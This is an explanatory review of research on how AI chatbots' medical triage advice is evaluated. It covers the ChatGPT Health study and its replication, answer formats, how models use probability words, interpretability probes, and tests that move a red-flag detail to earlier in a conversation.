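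The model can be told to answer with a letter that stands for an action. A common list has four levels: A means staying at home and watching the symptoms, B means an appointment in the next few weeks, C means an appointment within 24–48 hours, and D means going straight to the emergency department. Letters are easy to score and make it easy to see whether the advice changed, except when the change is too small to reach the next level. This format also prevents the model from asking a question or giving advice that depends on the reply.

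Free text is what users read, but someone has to decide what each reply recommends, and if they misread a reply, the mistake looks like the model's.

Some testers ask the model for a letter and a rating of its confidence in that answer, which doesn't measure the patient's risk. The rating may also be of little use for identifying wrong answers. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the 1,665 available ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots placed at a less urgent level.

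### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage recommendations. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported the test in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in *Nature Medicine* that February. The chatbot was running on GPT-5 mini, a small model, with reasoning.

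Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. Each of these 60 vignettes had 16 variants, covering every combination of the patient's race (Black or white), sex, a barrier to care such as poor insurance, and a comment from someone else such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". This made 960 prompts. The prompts all asked for a short explanation, one letter from A to D and a confidence rating. They also told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

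Three physicians set the correct levels. Half the vignettes had one correct level, and the other half, the edge cases, had two adjacent acceptable levels. The table covers the vignettes with one correct level.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
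| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

The chatbot recommended too much care in 65% of nonurgent cases and too little in 52% of emergencies. The abstract is easy to misread because it describes dangerous failures at the extremes and then gives 35% for nonurgent cases and 48% for emergencies, which are the shares the chatbot got right.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the chatbot is biased towards the middle of the scale. This would resemble relying on the base rate, as if everyone were a typical patient who needs an appointment soon. But some details changed its advice a great deal. For a man with a sore throat and a slight fever, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in 13 of 16 responses. When the message included a negative strep test and a normal white cell count, it correctly recommended staying at home in all 16. Across the nonurgent cases, adding such findings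 reduced over-triage from 95% to 34%.

A tester who records only the letter a chatbot chooses can miss other differences between its responses. In one pair of vignettes, a 27-year-old man described suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot answered C in all 32 responses. But a banner offering a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses to the version without test results and in none of the 16 responses to the version with normal blood tests, which have no bearing on the danger.

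### What the 52% and the odds ratio rest on

The 52% represents 33 errors in 64 responses to four vignettes about either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the errors. The other five came from the ketoacidosis vignette with laboratory results, and the chatbot made no errors on the version with symptoms alone.

Testing a chatbot on sixteen variants of one story is a poor substitute for testing it on sixteen different stories. When Ramaswamy and colleagues ran a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the chatbot told the patient to go to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding those responses to the total would lower the failure rate from 52% to 17%. Both rates depend on which illnesses the researchers chose, so neither is an estimate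 of how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general.

The chatbot's explanations are better evidence of the fault than the percentage is. In one asthma response, it called the patient's raised carbon dioxide "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then treated it as inconclusive and recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. The letter can't show whether the chatbot underestimated the risk or set too high a threshold for sending someone to hospital.

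The odds ratio of 11.7 describes how much a comment from friends or family changed the recommendation, and it applies only to the edge cases. The recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) without a comment and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one, which gives an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published figure is higher because it comes from a regression that allows for differences between vignettes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6.

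The abstract describes the comments as playing down the symptoms, but according to the methods section, some were false alarms. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a comment stayed within the acceptable range. The comments clearly had an effect, but it was smaller and less one-sided than the figure of 11.7 suggests.

### The replication

Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney suspected that the test's format had caused much of the failure rate. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies.

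The researchers wrote 17 new scenarios with the help of language models, under a physician's direction, and gave them to five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models were right 64% of the time under restrictions like those in the original prompt, and 70% when they received an ordinary patient's message and could answer freely. The researchers then changed only the answer format for a single asthma case and ran each version 25 times.

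| Model | Chose the letter for emergency care | Recommended emergency care in free text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

This evidence that forced letters create failures that don't exist in conversation looks strong, but it comes from one case. The title of an early version of the paper attributed the failures to the format and "not model capability". The models behaved differently on the prompts that the Mount Sinai researchers had released. GPT-5.2, which had often failed with letters, chose emergency care for all 32 variants of the symptom-only asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so for only 16. On the ketoacidosis prompts, Claude was right eight times out of eight without a comment from a friend or relative and once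 out of eight with one.

The second study used all 60 original vignettes, without the added comments and barriers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models on them, replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4. They also rewrote each vignette as a patient might have typed it, without changing any facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged which level each free-text reply recommended, and the researchers averaged their judgements.

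| Message | Answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt | Letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original wording, answer instructions removed | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Letter | 84% | 21% |

With the same patient-style message, the models under-triaged fewer of the emergencies when they had to pick a letter (21%) than when they wrote a reply (50%).

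The replies explain much of the gap. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage received a C, "within 24–48 hours". In the symptom-only ketoacidosis case, the models typically wrote that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scale has no level between C and "emergency department now", and the judges, who had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies, usually chose C.

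Most replies were like this. A keyword search found that 60% of the free-text answers made a more urgent step depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a direct question, both of which the original prompt had ruled out.

The measured rate of emergency under-triage also depended on which judge labeled the replies. For the same 24 replies to the original wording without the answer instructions, the rate was 46% with one judge's labels and 25% with the other's.

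Answer format doesn't affect smaller open models consistently either. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave the patient-style vignettes to three of them. Answering in free text instead of choosing a letter raised accuracy by 17 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B but lowered it by 10 points for Gemma 3 12B and by 7 for Qwen3-8B. Shuffling which letter stood for which action removed Gemma 3 4B's disadvantage with letters.

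### What the dispute settles

In the replication, six capable models read the same four emergency vignettes in the same format and under-triaged 17% of the time, always on the asthma case without test results. This refutes the idea that chatbots in general miss about half of emergencies. The replication also refutes the hopeful reading of its own first study, that forcing a model to answer with a letter hides sound judgement that free text would reveal.

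The replication does not show that the Mount Sinai results were wrong. It never tested ChatGPT Health, which was not available in Australia, and ChatGPT Health did give those 33 answers. The second study, which produced the 17%, also left out the variants with comments from friends and family. On the 60 prompts that both teams used, which were plain versions of the cases, ChatGPT Health was right 80% of the time, close to the 82% for the other, larger models. It under-triaged one of the four emergencies.

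The replication also doesn't show that the free-text advice was good enough. Its physician reviewed two of the replies that had counted as under-triage and judged C to be the appropriate level, whereas the physicians in the original study, working from published guidelines, had required D. For ketoacidosis, the difference may matter little in practice, since a person with type 1 diabetes probably owns a glucose meter and would know within minutes whether to leave for the hospital, but it would matter more for someone who stopped reading at "be seen today".

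The design also has a weakness, which the Macquarie researchers acknowledge. Each format produced a new response, so a difference between formats could come from a change in the advice or in how it was scored.

OpenAI objected to the original study on similar grounds. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, the company told CNBC that the tool is meant for ongoing conversations where people ask follow-up questions and add context. This fairly describes how people use chatbots, but it does not show that such conversations improve the advice. When the Macquarie researchers stopped requiring the model to answer with a letter, measured under-triage of the emergencies went up.

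Ramaswamy and colleagues had already acknowledged that a single letter can't capture hedged advice, but argued that their test was if anything too easy, because real users leave out information that the vignettes supplied. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, stood by the findings in an interview with NPR, saying that the chatbot handled textbook emergencies but struggled where there was an "element of time" (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*). In *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Mount Sinai announced plans to test updated versions. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published retest of ChatGPT Health itself, or reply from the Mount Sinai team to the replication.

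### A larger comparison of letters and conversation

Four emergency vignettes are too few to show how the format affects advice. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined cases from five sources, including the ChatGPT Health vignettes, online forum posts and conversations with chatbots. It compared single-letter answers with free-text replies on 527 cases that had one correct level, about half of them emergencies. Twelve models answered each case five times in each format, and GPT-4.1 judged the free-text replies. The percentages below are shares of all 527 cases.

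| Model | Over-triage, letter | Over-triage, free text | Under-triage, letter | Under-triage, free text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 7.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.5% | 3.6% | 16.5% | 28.6% |

All 12 models over-triaged less and under-triaged more in free text. When the two formats led to different triage levels, the free-text reply was less urgent 91% of the time. In emergencies, these replies often opened with a milder suggestion, such as calling a doctor, and listed the reasons to go to hospital further down.

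In free text the models became less urgent about everything, which made them more accurate on mild cases and less accurate on serious ones. This differs from falling back on the base rate, where a model gives too little weight to individual details and treats mild and serious cases too much alike. Its advice would then be too urgent for mild cases and not urgent enough for serious ones. In the terms used for paired cases, the level of the line fell, and there is no clear sign that its slope did. But these were unpaired cases on a four-level scale, so they can't rule out a change in slope.

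The result also depends on how GPT-4.1 labelled the urgency of the advice in each reply. Two of the researchers independently labelled 132 of the replies. GPT-4.1 agreed with one of them 75% of the time and with the other 84%, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. GPT-4.1's labels were not consistently less urgent than theirs, so bias in its labelling probably does not explain the shift. The low agreement between the researchers also means that readers of the same advice often disagree about how urgent it is.

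### What models mean by "unlikely"

Free-text advice usually expresses risk in words rather than numbers. To convert those words into probabilities, a tester has to know which probabilities the model uses them for and which probabilities readers take them to mean.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to rate 11 expressions of probability from 0 to 100. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave higher numbers for most of the others. The widest gap was for "possible", a word whose meaning people have long disagreed about, which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people.

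If a model uses "unlikely" for somewhat higher risks than the reader does, its warning will sound milder than its estimate, which could falsely reassure the reader even when the estimate is correct. The gap may be slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, by about two percentage points, though the evidence for this is weak. The models were defining the words in isolation, and they might use them differently when giving advice.

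The researchers then tested whether each model was consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a word that described that probability, and later asked what number the word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 percentage points of the original number, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was within 15. Mistral 7B's was off by 27, a larger error than it would have made by answering 50 every time.

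Even an error of 4.5 percentage points is large for medical risks. The two risks in the worked example, 0.1% and 4.8%, are only 4.7 points apart, yet they fall on opposite sides of NICE's 3% threshold. Words are therefore too imprecise to measure an update of that kind. Testers should still record them, because they affect how worried the reader will be, but should not convert them into log-odds.

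### Which formats to combine

Free text should be the main format in a test of advice, since it is what people receive. Letters and numbers can then help to explain the failures. A tester could run each version of a case in three ways:

- Send the message as a user would, save the reply, and then ask the model in the same conversation which level on the scale matches the advice it has just given. Comparing this letter with the judges' label helps to separate a scoring problem from a change in the advice.
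- In a new session, ask for a letter directly. The options should include "today" and "depends on something I would need to know", and their order should vary between runs.
- In another new session, ask how many of 10,000 people with the same details would have the condition. This needs its own session because asking for figures first can change what follows, as it did when Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery.

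If a reply depends on a check, such as a glucose reading, the tester can supply the result from a prewritten script and score the model's next reply. The Macquarie researchers consider this the most important experiment the field has not yet run.

### Auditing the scores

Researchers should write the scoring rules for free text before anyone reads a reply. For each reply, the scorer should record the action recommended now, the deadline, and any condition that would change the advice. Replies that recommend nothing definite need their own category. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on respiratory questions, had such a category, which contained 2 of ChatGPT-5.5's 150 responses and 6 of Grok 4.1's. Counting Grok's 6 as advice to wait would have raised its under-triage rate from 13% to 17%.

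Language models can do most of the scoring, preferably two from different developers, with results reported for each model and combined. The models should not see the answer key or be told which version of the case has the red flag. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), which evaluated triage tools for patients, concludes that model judges should be checked against clinicians and should not replace them.

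For that check, clinicians should label about 100 randomly chosen replies without seeing the judges' labels. If they agree with a judge on 90 of them, the true rate of agreement is probably between about 84% and 96%. They should also review every reply the judges disagree on, but keep those results separate, because a sample of hard cases is a poor basis for estimating the overall error rate.

The clinicians need to say what each reply tells the person to do and, separately, whether that is good advice. In the replication, the physician re-examined 15 disputed replies and agreed with at least one judge every time about what the reply recommended. But the physician's own view of the right level of care matched the answer key in only 6. Most of the apparent scoring errors were disagreements about medicine, which a better judge would not have fixed.

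In a paired test, a small rate of scoring errors can produce a larger rate of false differences. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of replies at random as "wait" or "act". If a model gives Ann and Ruth the same advice, the labels will differ in 18% of pairs (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and in half of those the model will appear to have responded correctly to the red flag. The tester can measure this noise by having the judge score pairs of replies to the same baseline message, then having clinicians check how often replies with different labels give the same advice.

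## Finding where a red flag is lost

If a model gives Ruth the same advice as Ann, a tester can't tell from the advice alone what went wrong, and each possible fault needs a different remedy. The model may have started from the wrong base rate, missed the weight loss, underestimated its importance, or estimated the risk correctly and then given advice that didn't follow from it.

### Four faults that lead to the same advice

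In the worked example, a detail with a likelihood ratio of 50 should raise a risk from 0.1% to 4.8%, past a 3% threshold for action. The table shows how four models could each still tell the person to wait.

| Fault | Stated risk without the detail | Stated risk with the detail | Hint that should correct the advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting rate too low | 0.02% | 1.0% | The correct base rate |
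| Detail not noticed | 0.1% | 0.1% | "Please take the weight loss into account" |
| Detail given too little weight | 0.1% | 0.7% | The likelihood ratio |
| Advice doesn't follow from the risk | 0.1% | 4.8% | The threshold for action |

The tester asks for the two risks in separate sessions, then asks for advice again with one hint added at a time. The hint that corrects the advice points to the fault. If no single hint works, the tester can combine them, because a model may have more than one fault. The tester also adds the same kinds of hint to Ann's message where they make sense, since a model might become more cautious after any hint at all.

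The hints are most useful when the stated risk doesn't change. A model that answers 0.1% both times may have missed the weight loss, or it may have considered it and wrongly judged it irrelevant. A hint that points to the weight loss without explaining it should help only in the first case. Checking whether the reply mentions the weight loss is a weaker test, since a model can repeat a detail in its opening summary without using it. Asking the model to list the red flags is weaker still, because it prompts the model to look for them when the original question did not.

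No published study seems to run all four checks on the same cases. Each existing study isolates one or two of the faults.

### Triage as the conversation unfolds

When a patient arrives at an emergency department, a nurse asks the reason for the visit (the chief complaint), then takes measurements and a history. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use the measurements and history.

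The models rated urgency on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (needs no tests or treatments that count as resources). The prompt included the full rules for the index. The models rated 425 simulated conversations, which language models had generated from real hospital records, and 50 that two experienced emergency clinicians had written. Each model gave a rating at five checkpoints: after the first four turns, which cover the complaint, and then after a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the remaining turns. For comparison, the models also rated the written records behind the simulated conversations.

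The measure of agreement is the quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error expected by chance)

The error is the square of the number of levels between the model's rating and the correct one, so confusing level 1 with level 5 counts 16 times as much as being one level off. The chance figure comes from pairing the model's ratings with the correct ones at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a model that rated everyone 3 would get 0.

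| Model | Written record | Simulated, first four turns | Simulated, whole conversation | Clinician-written, first four turns | Clinician-written, whole conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
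| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Reading the rest of the conversation didn't help. The only statistically clear changes between the first and last checkpoints were declines by the two Qwen models on the simulated conversations. The clinician-written set is too small to rule out moderate gains. For example, Claude's final score on that set has a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.66.

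The ratings clustered at levels 2 and 3. Every model under-triaged the most urgent patients, and many mild cases were also rated 2 or 3. This clustering alone could account for much of the low agreement. If the five levels were equally common, a model that rated patients at levels 1 and 2 as 2 and everyone else as 3 would never put a less urgent patient ahead of a more urgent one, but its kappa would be only 0.5.

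Srirag and colleagues then let the models choose, at each checkpoint, whether to give a rating or wait for more of the conversation. Three clinicians did the same exercise on 50 of the simulated conversations. Most models usually answered after a quarter or half of the later turns, while the clinicians tended to wait longer. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.295. GPT-5.5 scored 0.280 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.215. The clinicians scored about 0.9. (The abstract gives their range as 0.887 to 0.929, but the results table lists one at 0.943.) The clinicians were co-authors of the paper and had three months to two years of emergency experience, but they never saw the correct ratings. Their scores show that the conversations contained enough information to rate the patients well.

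Claude and GPT-5.5 each listed the red flags in the later turns, using a prompt that described six categories to look for. In the simulated conversations, they agreed on an average of 3.8 red flags per patient at level 1 and 1.8 at level 5. In the clinician-written conversations, the averages were 5.0 and 0.8. The models could therefore probably recognise red flags, but they may not have noticed the same ones when they rated urgency without being told to look for them.

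### What deleting and reordering the turns showed

Srirag and colleagues altered the simulated conversations and reran the test to find out which part determined the ratings. Deleting the four turns about the chief complaint reduced agreement at the first checkpoint by 0.03 to 0.21, depending on the model. Deleting stretches of later turns made almost no difference. The researchers concluded that the chief complaint anchors the rating at every checkpoint.

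The results for whole conversations fit that conclusion less well. When a model had all the other turns, deleting the complaint lowered agreement by only 0.01 to 0.09. Shuffling the turns changed agreement by less than 0.03, and moving the complaint to the end left it within 0.04 of the original. If the ratings had depended mainly on the complaint, deleting it should have lowered agreement much more. One explanation is that the later turns reveal the complaint, since the models could reconstruct it fairly well from those turns alone. It seems that either the complaint or the later turns were enough for a mediocre rating, and that having both was no better.

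The ratings weren't literally fixed either. Each checkpoint was a fresh prompt without the model's earlier answer, and agreement with the correct ratings could stay steady even if individual patients' ratings changed. For the four open models, the researchers could also read the probability assigned to the correct level. In the simulated conversations, it fell as the evidence accumulated. For Qwen 3.5 9B, the typical (geometric mean) probability fell from about 11% to 5%, compared with 20% for an even spread over the five levels. The later turns therefore did affect these models, but often by making them more confident in a wrong answer. In the clinician-written conversations, the probability of the correct level also ended lower than it began for three of the four models.

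### Is anchoring the same as falling back on a base rate?

The two can look identical. Backache is Ruth's chief complaint, and it also places her in the reference class of people with backache, most of whom have nothing serious. A model that focuses on the complaint and ignores her weight loss gives her advice that suits the average member of that class.

But anchoring depends on the order of the symptoms, so a tester can separate it from falling back on a base rate by having Ruth mention the weight loss first and the backache last. A model that anchors on the first symptom should then take the weight loss seriously, while a model that falls back on the typical backache should give the same advice as before. In the triage study, order made little difference once the models had the whole conversation, which counts against anchoring in the strict sense.

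The clustering at levels 2 and 3 looks more like reliance on a base rate. The researchers chose roughly equal numbers of patients at each level, but real emergency departments see far fewer patients at the extremes. A model that expected the usual mix of patients, and gave too little weight to the evidence about each one, would produce this pattern. The study can't confirm this explanation, because nobody asked the models what mix they expected. A simple check would be to tell the models that all five levels were equally common.

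### Recognising a danger and acting on it

In several other studies, models identified a danger and then gave advice that didn't reflect it. In *GrandGuard*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote requests that are riskier for older people, such as how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. They gave ten models 500 of these requests and, in a separate test, asked whether each request was safe. A reply counted as safe only if it mentioned the age-related danger and didn't encourage it.

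| Model | Requests it called unsafe | Replies that were safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 45% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8% | 23% |

Gemini's results suggest that it recognised the danger but didn't act on it, while GPT-4.1 mini's suggest that it mostly failed to recognise the danger. However, every request in this comparison was risky, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100% in the first column. Asking whether a request is safe also draws the model's attention to the danger, just as asking for red flags does.

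*DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models support people in a crisis, avoids the second problem by measuring recognition and advice in the same conversation. Models met every criterion for identifying the crisis in 36,337 conversations, but in 35% of these they failed at least one criterion about directing the person to help. The failure rate was 16% for the strongest model and 70% for the weakest. The researchers read 200 of the failures and found mostly incomplete or generic guidance. This resembles telling Ruth that weight loss can be important and then suggesting that she see a doctor if she is concerned.

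Incomplete advice can still be correct. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), clinicians read 300 replies to medical questions where the recommendations had changed. They judged that 92% of the replies recognised the change and only 52% applied it fully, but 79% were clinically correct.

More recent models show a similar gap on hospital records. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the record up to each of 240 decision points in 40 real cases and asked them to pick out the relevant evidence, describe the patient's current state and propose the next actions. Answers received F1 scores, which are high only when an answer includes most of the physicians' reference answer and little else. Across 12 models, the median score was 48% for evidence, 18% for the patient's state and 12% for actions. GPT-5.6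 Sol scored 56%, 28% and 21%. Even when models had recognised a piece of evidence, they failed 74% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, to make the change it called for.

The fall from 48% to 12% overstates the problem, because selecting items from a record is easier than writing a plan that matches someone else's. The comparison with three physicians, who answered 50 of the same decision points under the same conditions, is more informative. The physicians outscored the average model by 10 percentage points at linking evidence to conclusions, 13 at describing the patient's state and 19 at choosing actions, so the models' disadvantage grew as the task moved from evidence to action.

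### Reading urgency from a model's internal activity

Researchers can look for the red flag inside an open model. They record the model's internal activity as it processes a case and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct answer from that activity. If the probe succeeds when the model's answer is wrong, researchers usually argue that the information was present but the model failed to use it.

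Fraile Navarro and colleagues did this in their study of three small open models, using the 60 vignettes from the ChatGPT Health test. The probe predicted whether emergency care was an acceptable answer. The table gives its AUC, where 0.5 is chance, for prompts that required a letter as the answer. Results for free-text answers were similar.

| Model | While reading the case | Just before the answer |
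| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The probe read urgency almost perfectly from activity during the case, but less well from activity at the last token (a word or piece of a word) before the answer. The drop was statistically clear for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B. Some of it may come from the method, because the first column uses the peak activity across the whole case and the second uses a single token. Qwen3-8B chose an acceptable letter in 75% of cases, more than it could have scored by always giving the same letter, so some information about urgency must have reached the answer in a form that the probe missed.

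Detecting urgency with a probe doesn't prove that the model uses the same signal. When the researchers altered the internal features most closely associated with the answer format in Gemma 3 4B, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed.

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a widely quoted gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action in a language model. The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, 400 patient messages and vignettes, of which 144 described a hazard. The model's written replies flagged 45% of the hazards, while a probe of its internal activity had an AUC of 98%. The researchers calculated the gap by subtracting the first figure from the second.

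That subtraction mixes two different measures. An AUC describes how well a probe ranks cases, while 45% is the share of hazards the model flagged. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison, with the probe right in 96% of cases and the model in 70%, a gap of 26 points. Much of the remaining gap came from the scoring. A program searched the replies for phrases such as "call your doctor", but the model was writing to a care coordinator and often used phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider" instead. With a better list of phrases, the share of hazards flagged rose from 45% to 73%.

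The probe's task was also easier than it seems. A physician wrote half of the 400 cases, and these contained 132 of the 144 hazards. The other half were real messages to a health programme, nearly all of them harmless. A probe that only distinguished between the two halves would have an AUC of 0.83. The model still missed 27% of the hazards under the better scoring, but the study doesn't establish that it internally represented nearly all of them.

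Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the answers by changing the model's internal activity. Their most successful method fixed 24% of the missed hazards but spoiled 6% of the correct answers. This suggests that the signal the probe detects has a limited effect on what the model writes.

### Comparing stated risks with decisions

Yamin and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, developed a test that needs no access to a model's internals. They ask the model for a probability and a decision in separate sessions, then check whether the decision helps predict the true outcome once the probability is known.

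Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 30% risk of heart disease but diagnoses it in only 40 of them. If the stated risk reflected all the information the model had about the disease, the disease should be equally common among those 40 and the other 60. If it is more common among the 40, the diagnoses drew on information that the stated risk left out. The test makes no assumption about how the model weighs a missed case against a false alarm.

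The researchers ran the test on four diagnosis tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the error in predicting the outcome, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Reduction in error | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
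| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |

A more sensitive statistical test found that every model's decisions on every task contained information that its stated risks did not. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the amount was small on average, so their stated risks were a reasonable guide to the assessments behind their decisions. For Llama 4 Scout, a low update slope did not necessarily mean that the model had underweighted the evidence, because its stated risks might have understated how much its assessment changed.

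The researchers also checked whether decisions shifted consistently as the stated risk rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and clearly shifted the opposite way in only one, Llama 4 Scout on fever. This is mild evidence against the idea that models usually estimate a risk and then ignore it. But the test can't detect a threshold in the wrong place. A model that recommended action only once the risk reached 90% would pass, so a tester still has to compare the advice with an outside standard such as NICE's 3% threshold.

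### Which causes have direct evidence

Typical cases probably dominate the text that models learn from. Most writing about backaches, for example, is about ones that went away, and a model trained to predict such text might learn the usual outcome better than the exceptions. This explanation is plausible and fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that models often kept a diagnosis after the features supporting it had changed. But none of these studies varied the training text, so the evidence is indirect.

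Preference training, the part of post-training that relies on ratings, could also be responsible if raters like calm, moderate replies. The closest to direct evidence is Laubrock's comparison of models before and after post-training. Post-training made the models respond more to a stated base rate and made them worse at telling individual texts apart. But the experiment concerned AI-written texts and didn't separate preference training from the other stages of post-training. Yamin and colleagues suggest that preference training might distort the probabilities a model states, but they didn't test this.

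Researchers have tested early commitment more directly than any other possible cause, but it doesn't explain the triage results well. The models answered too early when they could choose when to answer. They did no better when they had to read to the end, though, so waiting would probably not have helped them much. Srirag and colleagues also had all six models reason before answering, which should have raised their scores if the problem were settling on an answer before thinking. Agreement still didn't improve as the conversation went on.

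Some models may be reluctant to recommend anything definite. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, measured how often models had the relevant knowledge but did not commit to a decision. The rate ranged from 3.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus, and the most cautious models had the highest rates. Gemini committed more readily but was often wrong, so its low rate does not indicate better judgement.

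Some developers of open models release versions from several stages of training. Running the same paired cases on each version would show whether the response to a red flag is already weak after pre-training or weakens later, when the model learns to be an assistant.

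## Testing with details given earlier or left out

Most of the tests so far gave the model everything it needed in the message or case it was shown. In real conversations, a relevant detail may have come up earlier or not at all. Ruth may have mentioned her weight loss last month, while asking about clothes that no longer fit, and today ask only about her back. Or she may never mention it, because she doesn't connect it with her backache. A test that puts the backache and the weight loss in one message can't show what a model would do in either situation.

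### Planting the detail at a distance

To test the effect of distance, the tester keeps Ruth's final question about her back the same and changes only where the weight loss appears:

- in the final message itself
- five turns earlier in the same conversation
- fifty turns earlier in the same conversation
- in a separate conversation some weeks earlier, with the assistant's memory switched on

If the model recommends prompt care in 80% of replies to the first version and 30% of replies to the last, the distance has lowered the rate by 50 percentage points. The text in between should be ordinary conversation about other things. Each position also needs a version with an irrelevant detail, like the doorbell in the burst-pipe example, because a long conversation might change the advice by itself.

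Two more versions check for the opposite error. In one, the person who lost weight is Ruth's neighbour. In the other, Ruth lost weight on a diet two years ago and has since regained it. Neither fact should change the advice about her back. *MedMT-Bench* (2026) includes long medical conversations about several people, in which a model can confuse one person's details with another's. *MemEvoBench* (2026) covers remembered advice that has become unsafe because the user has become pregnant, grown older or developed a new illness.

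When the detail comes from a separate conversation, the assistant may have failed to save it, failed to retrieve it, or retrieved it without using it. The tester therefore needs a record of what the memory system passed to the model. For the same reason, *PReMind* (2026), a test of assistants that combine photographs with stored facts about the user, scores access to the memory separately from the response to the hazard.

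### Facts that are stored but not retrieved

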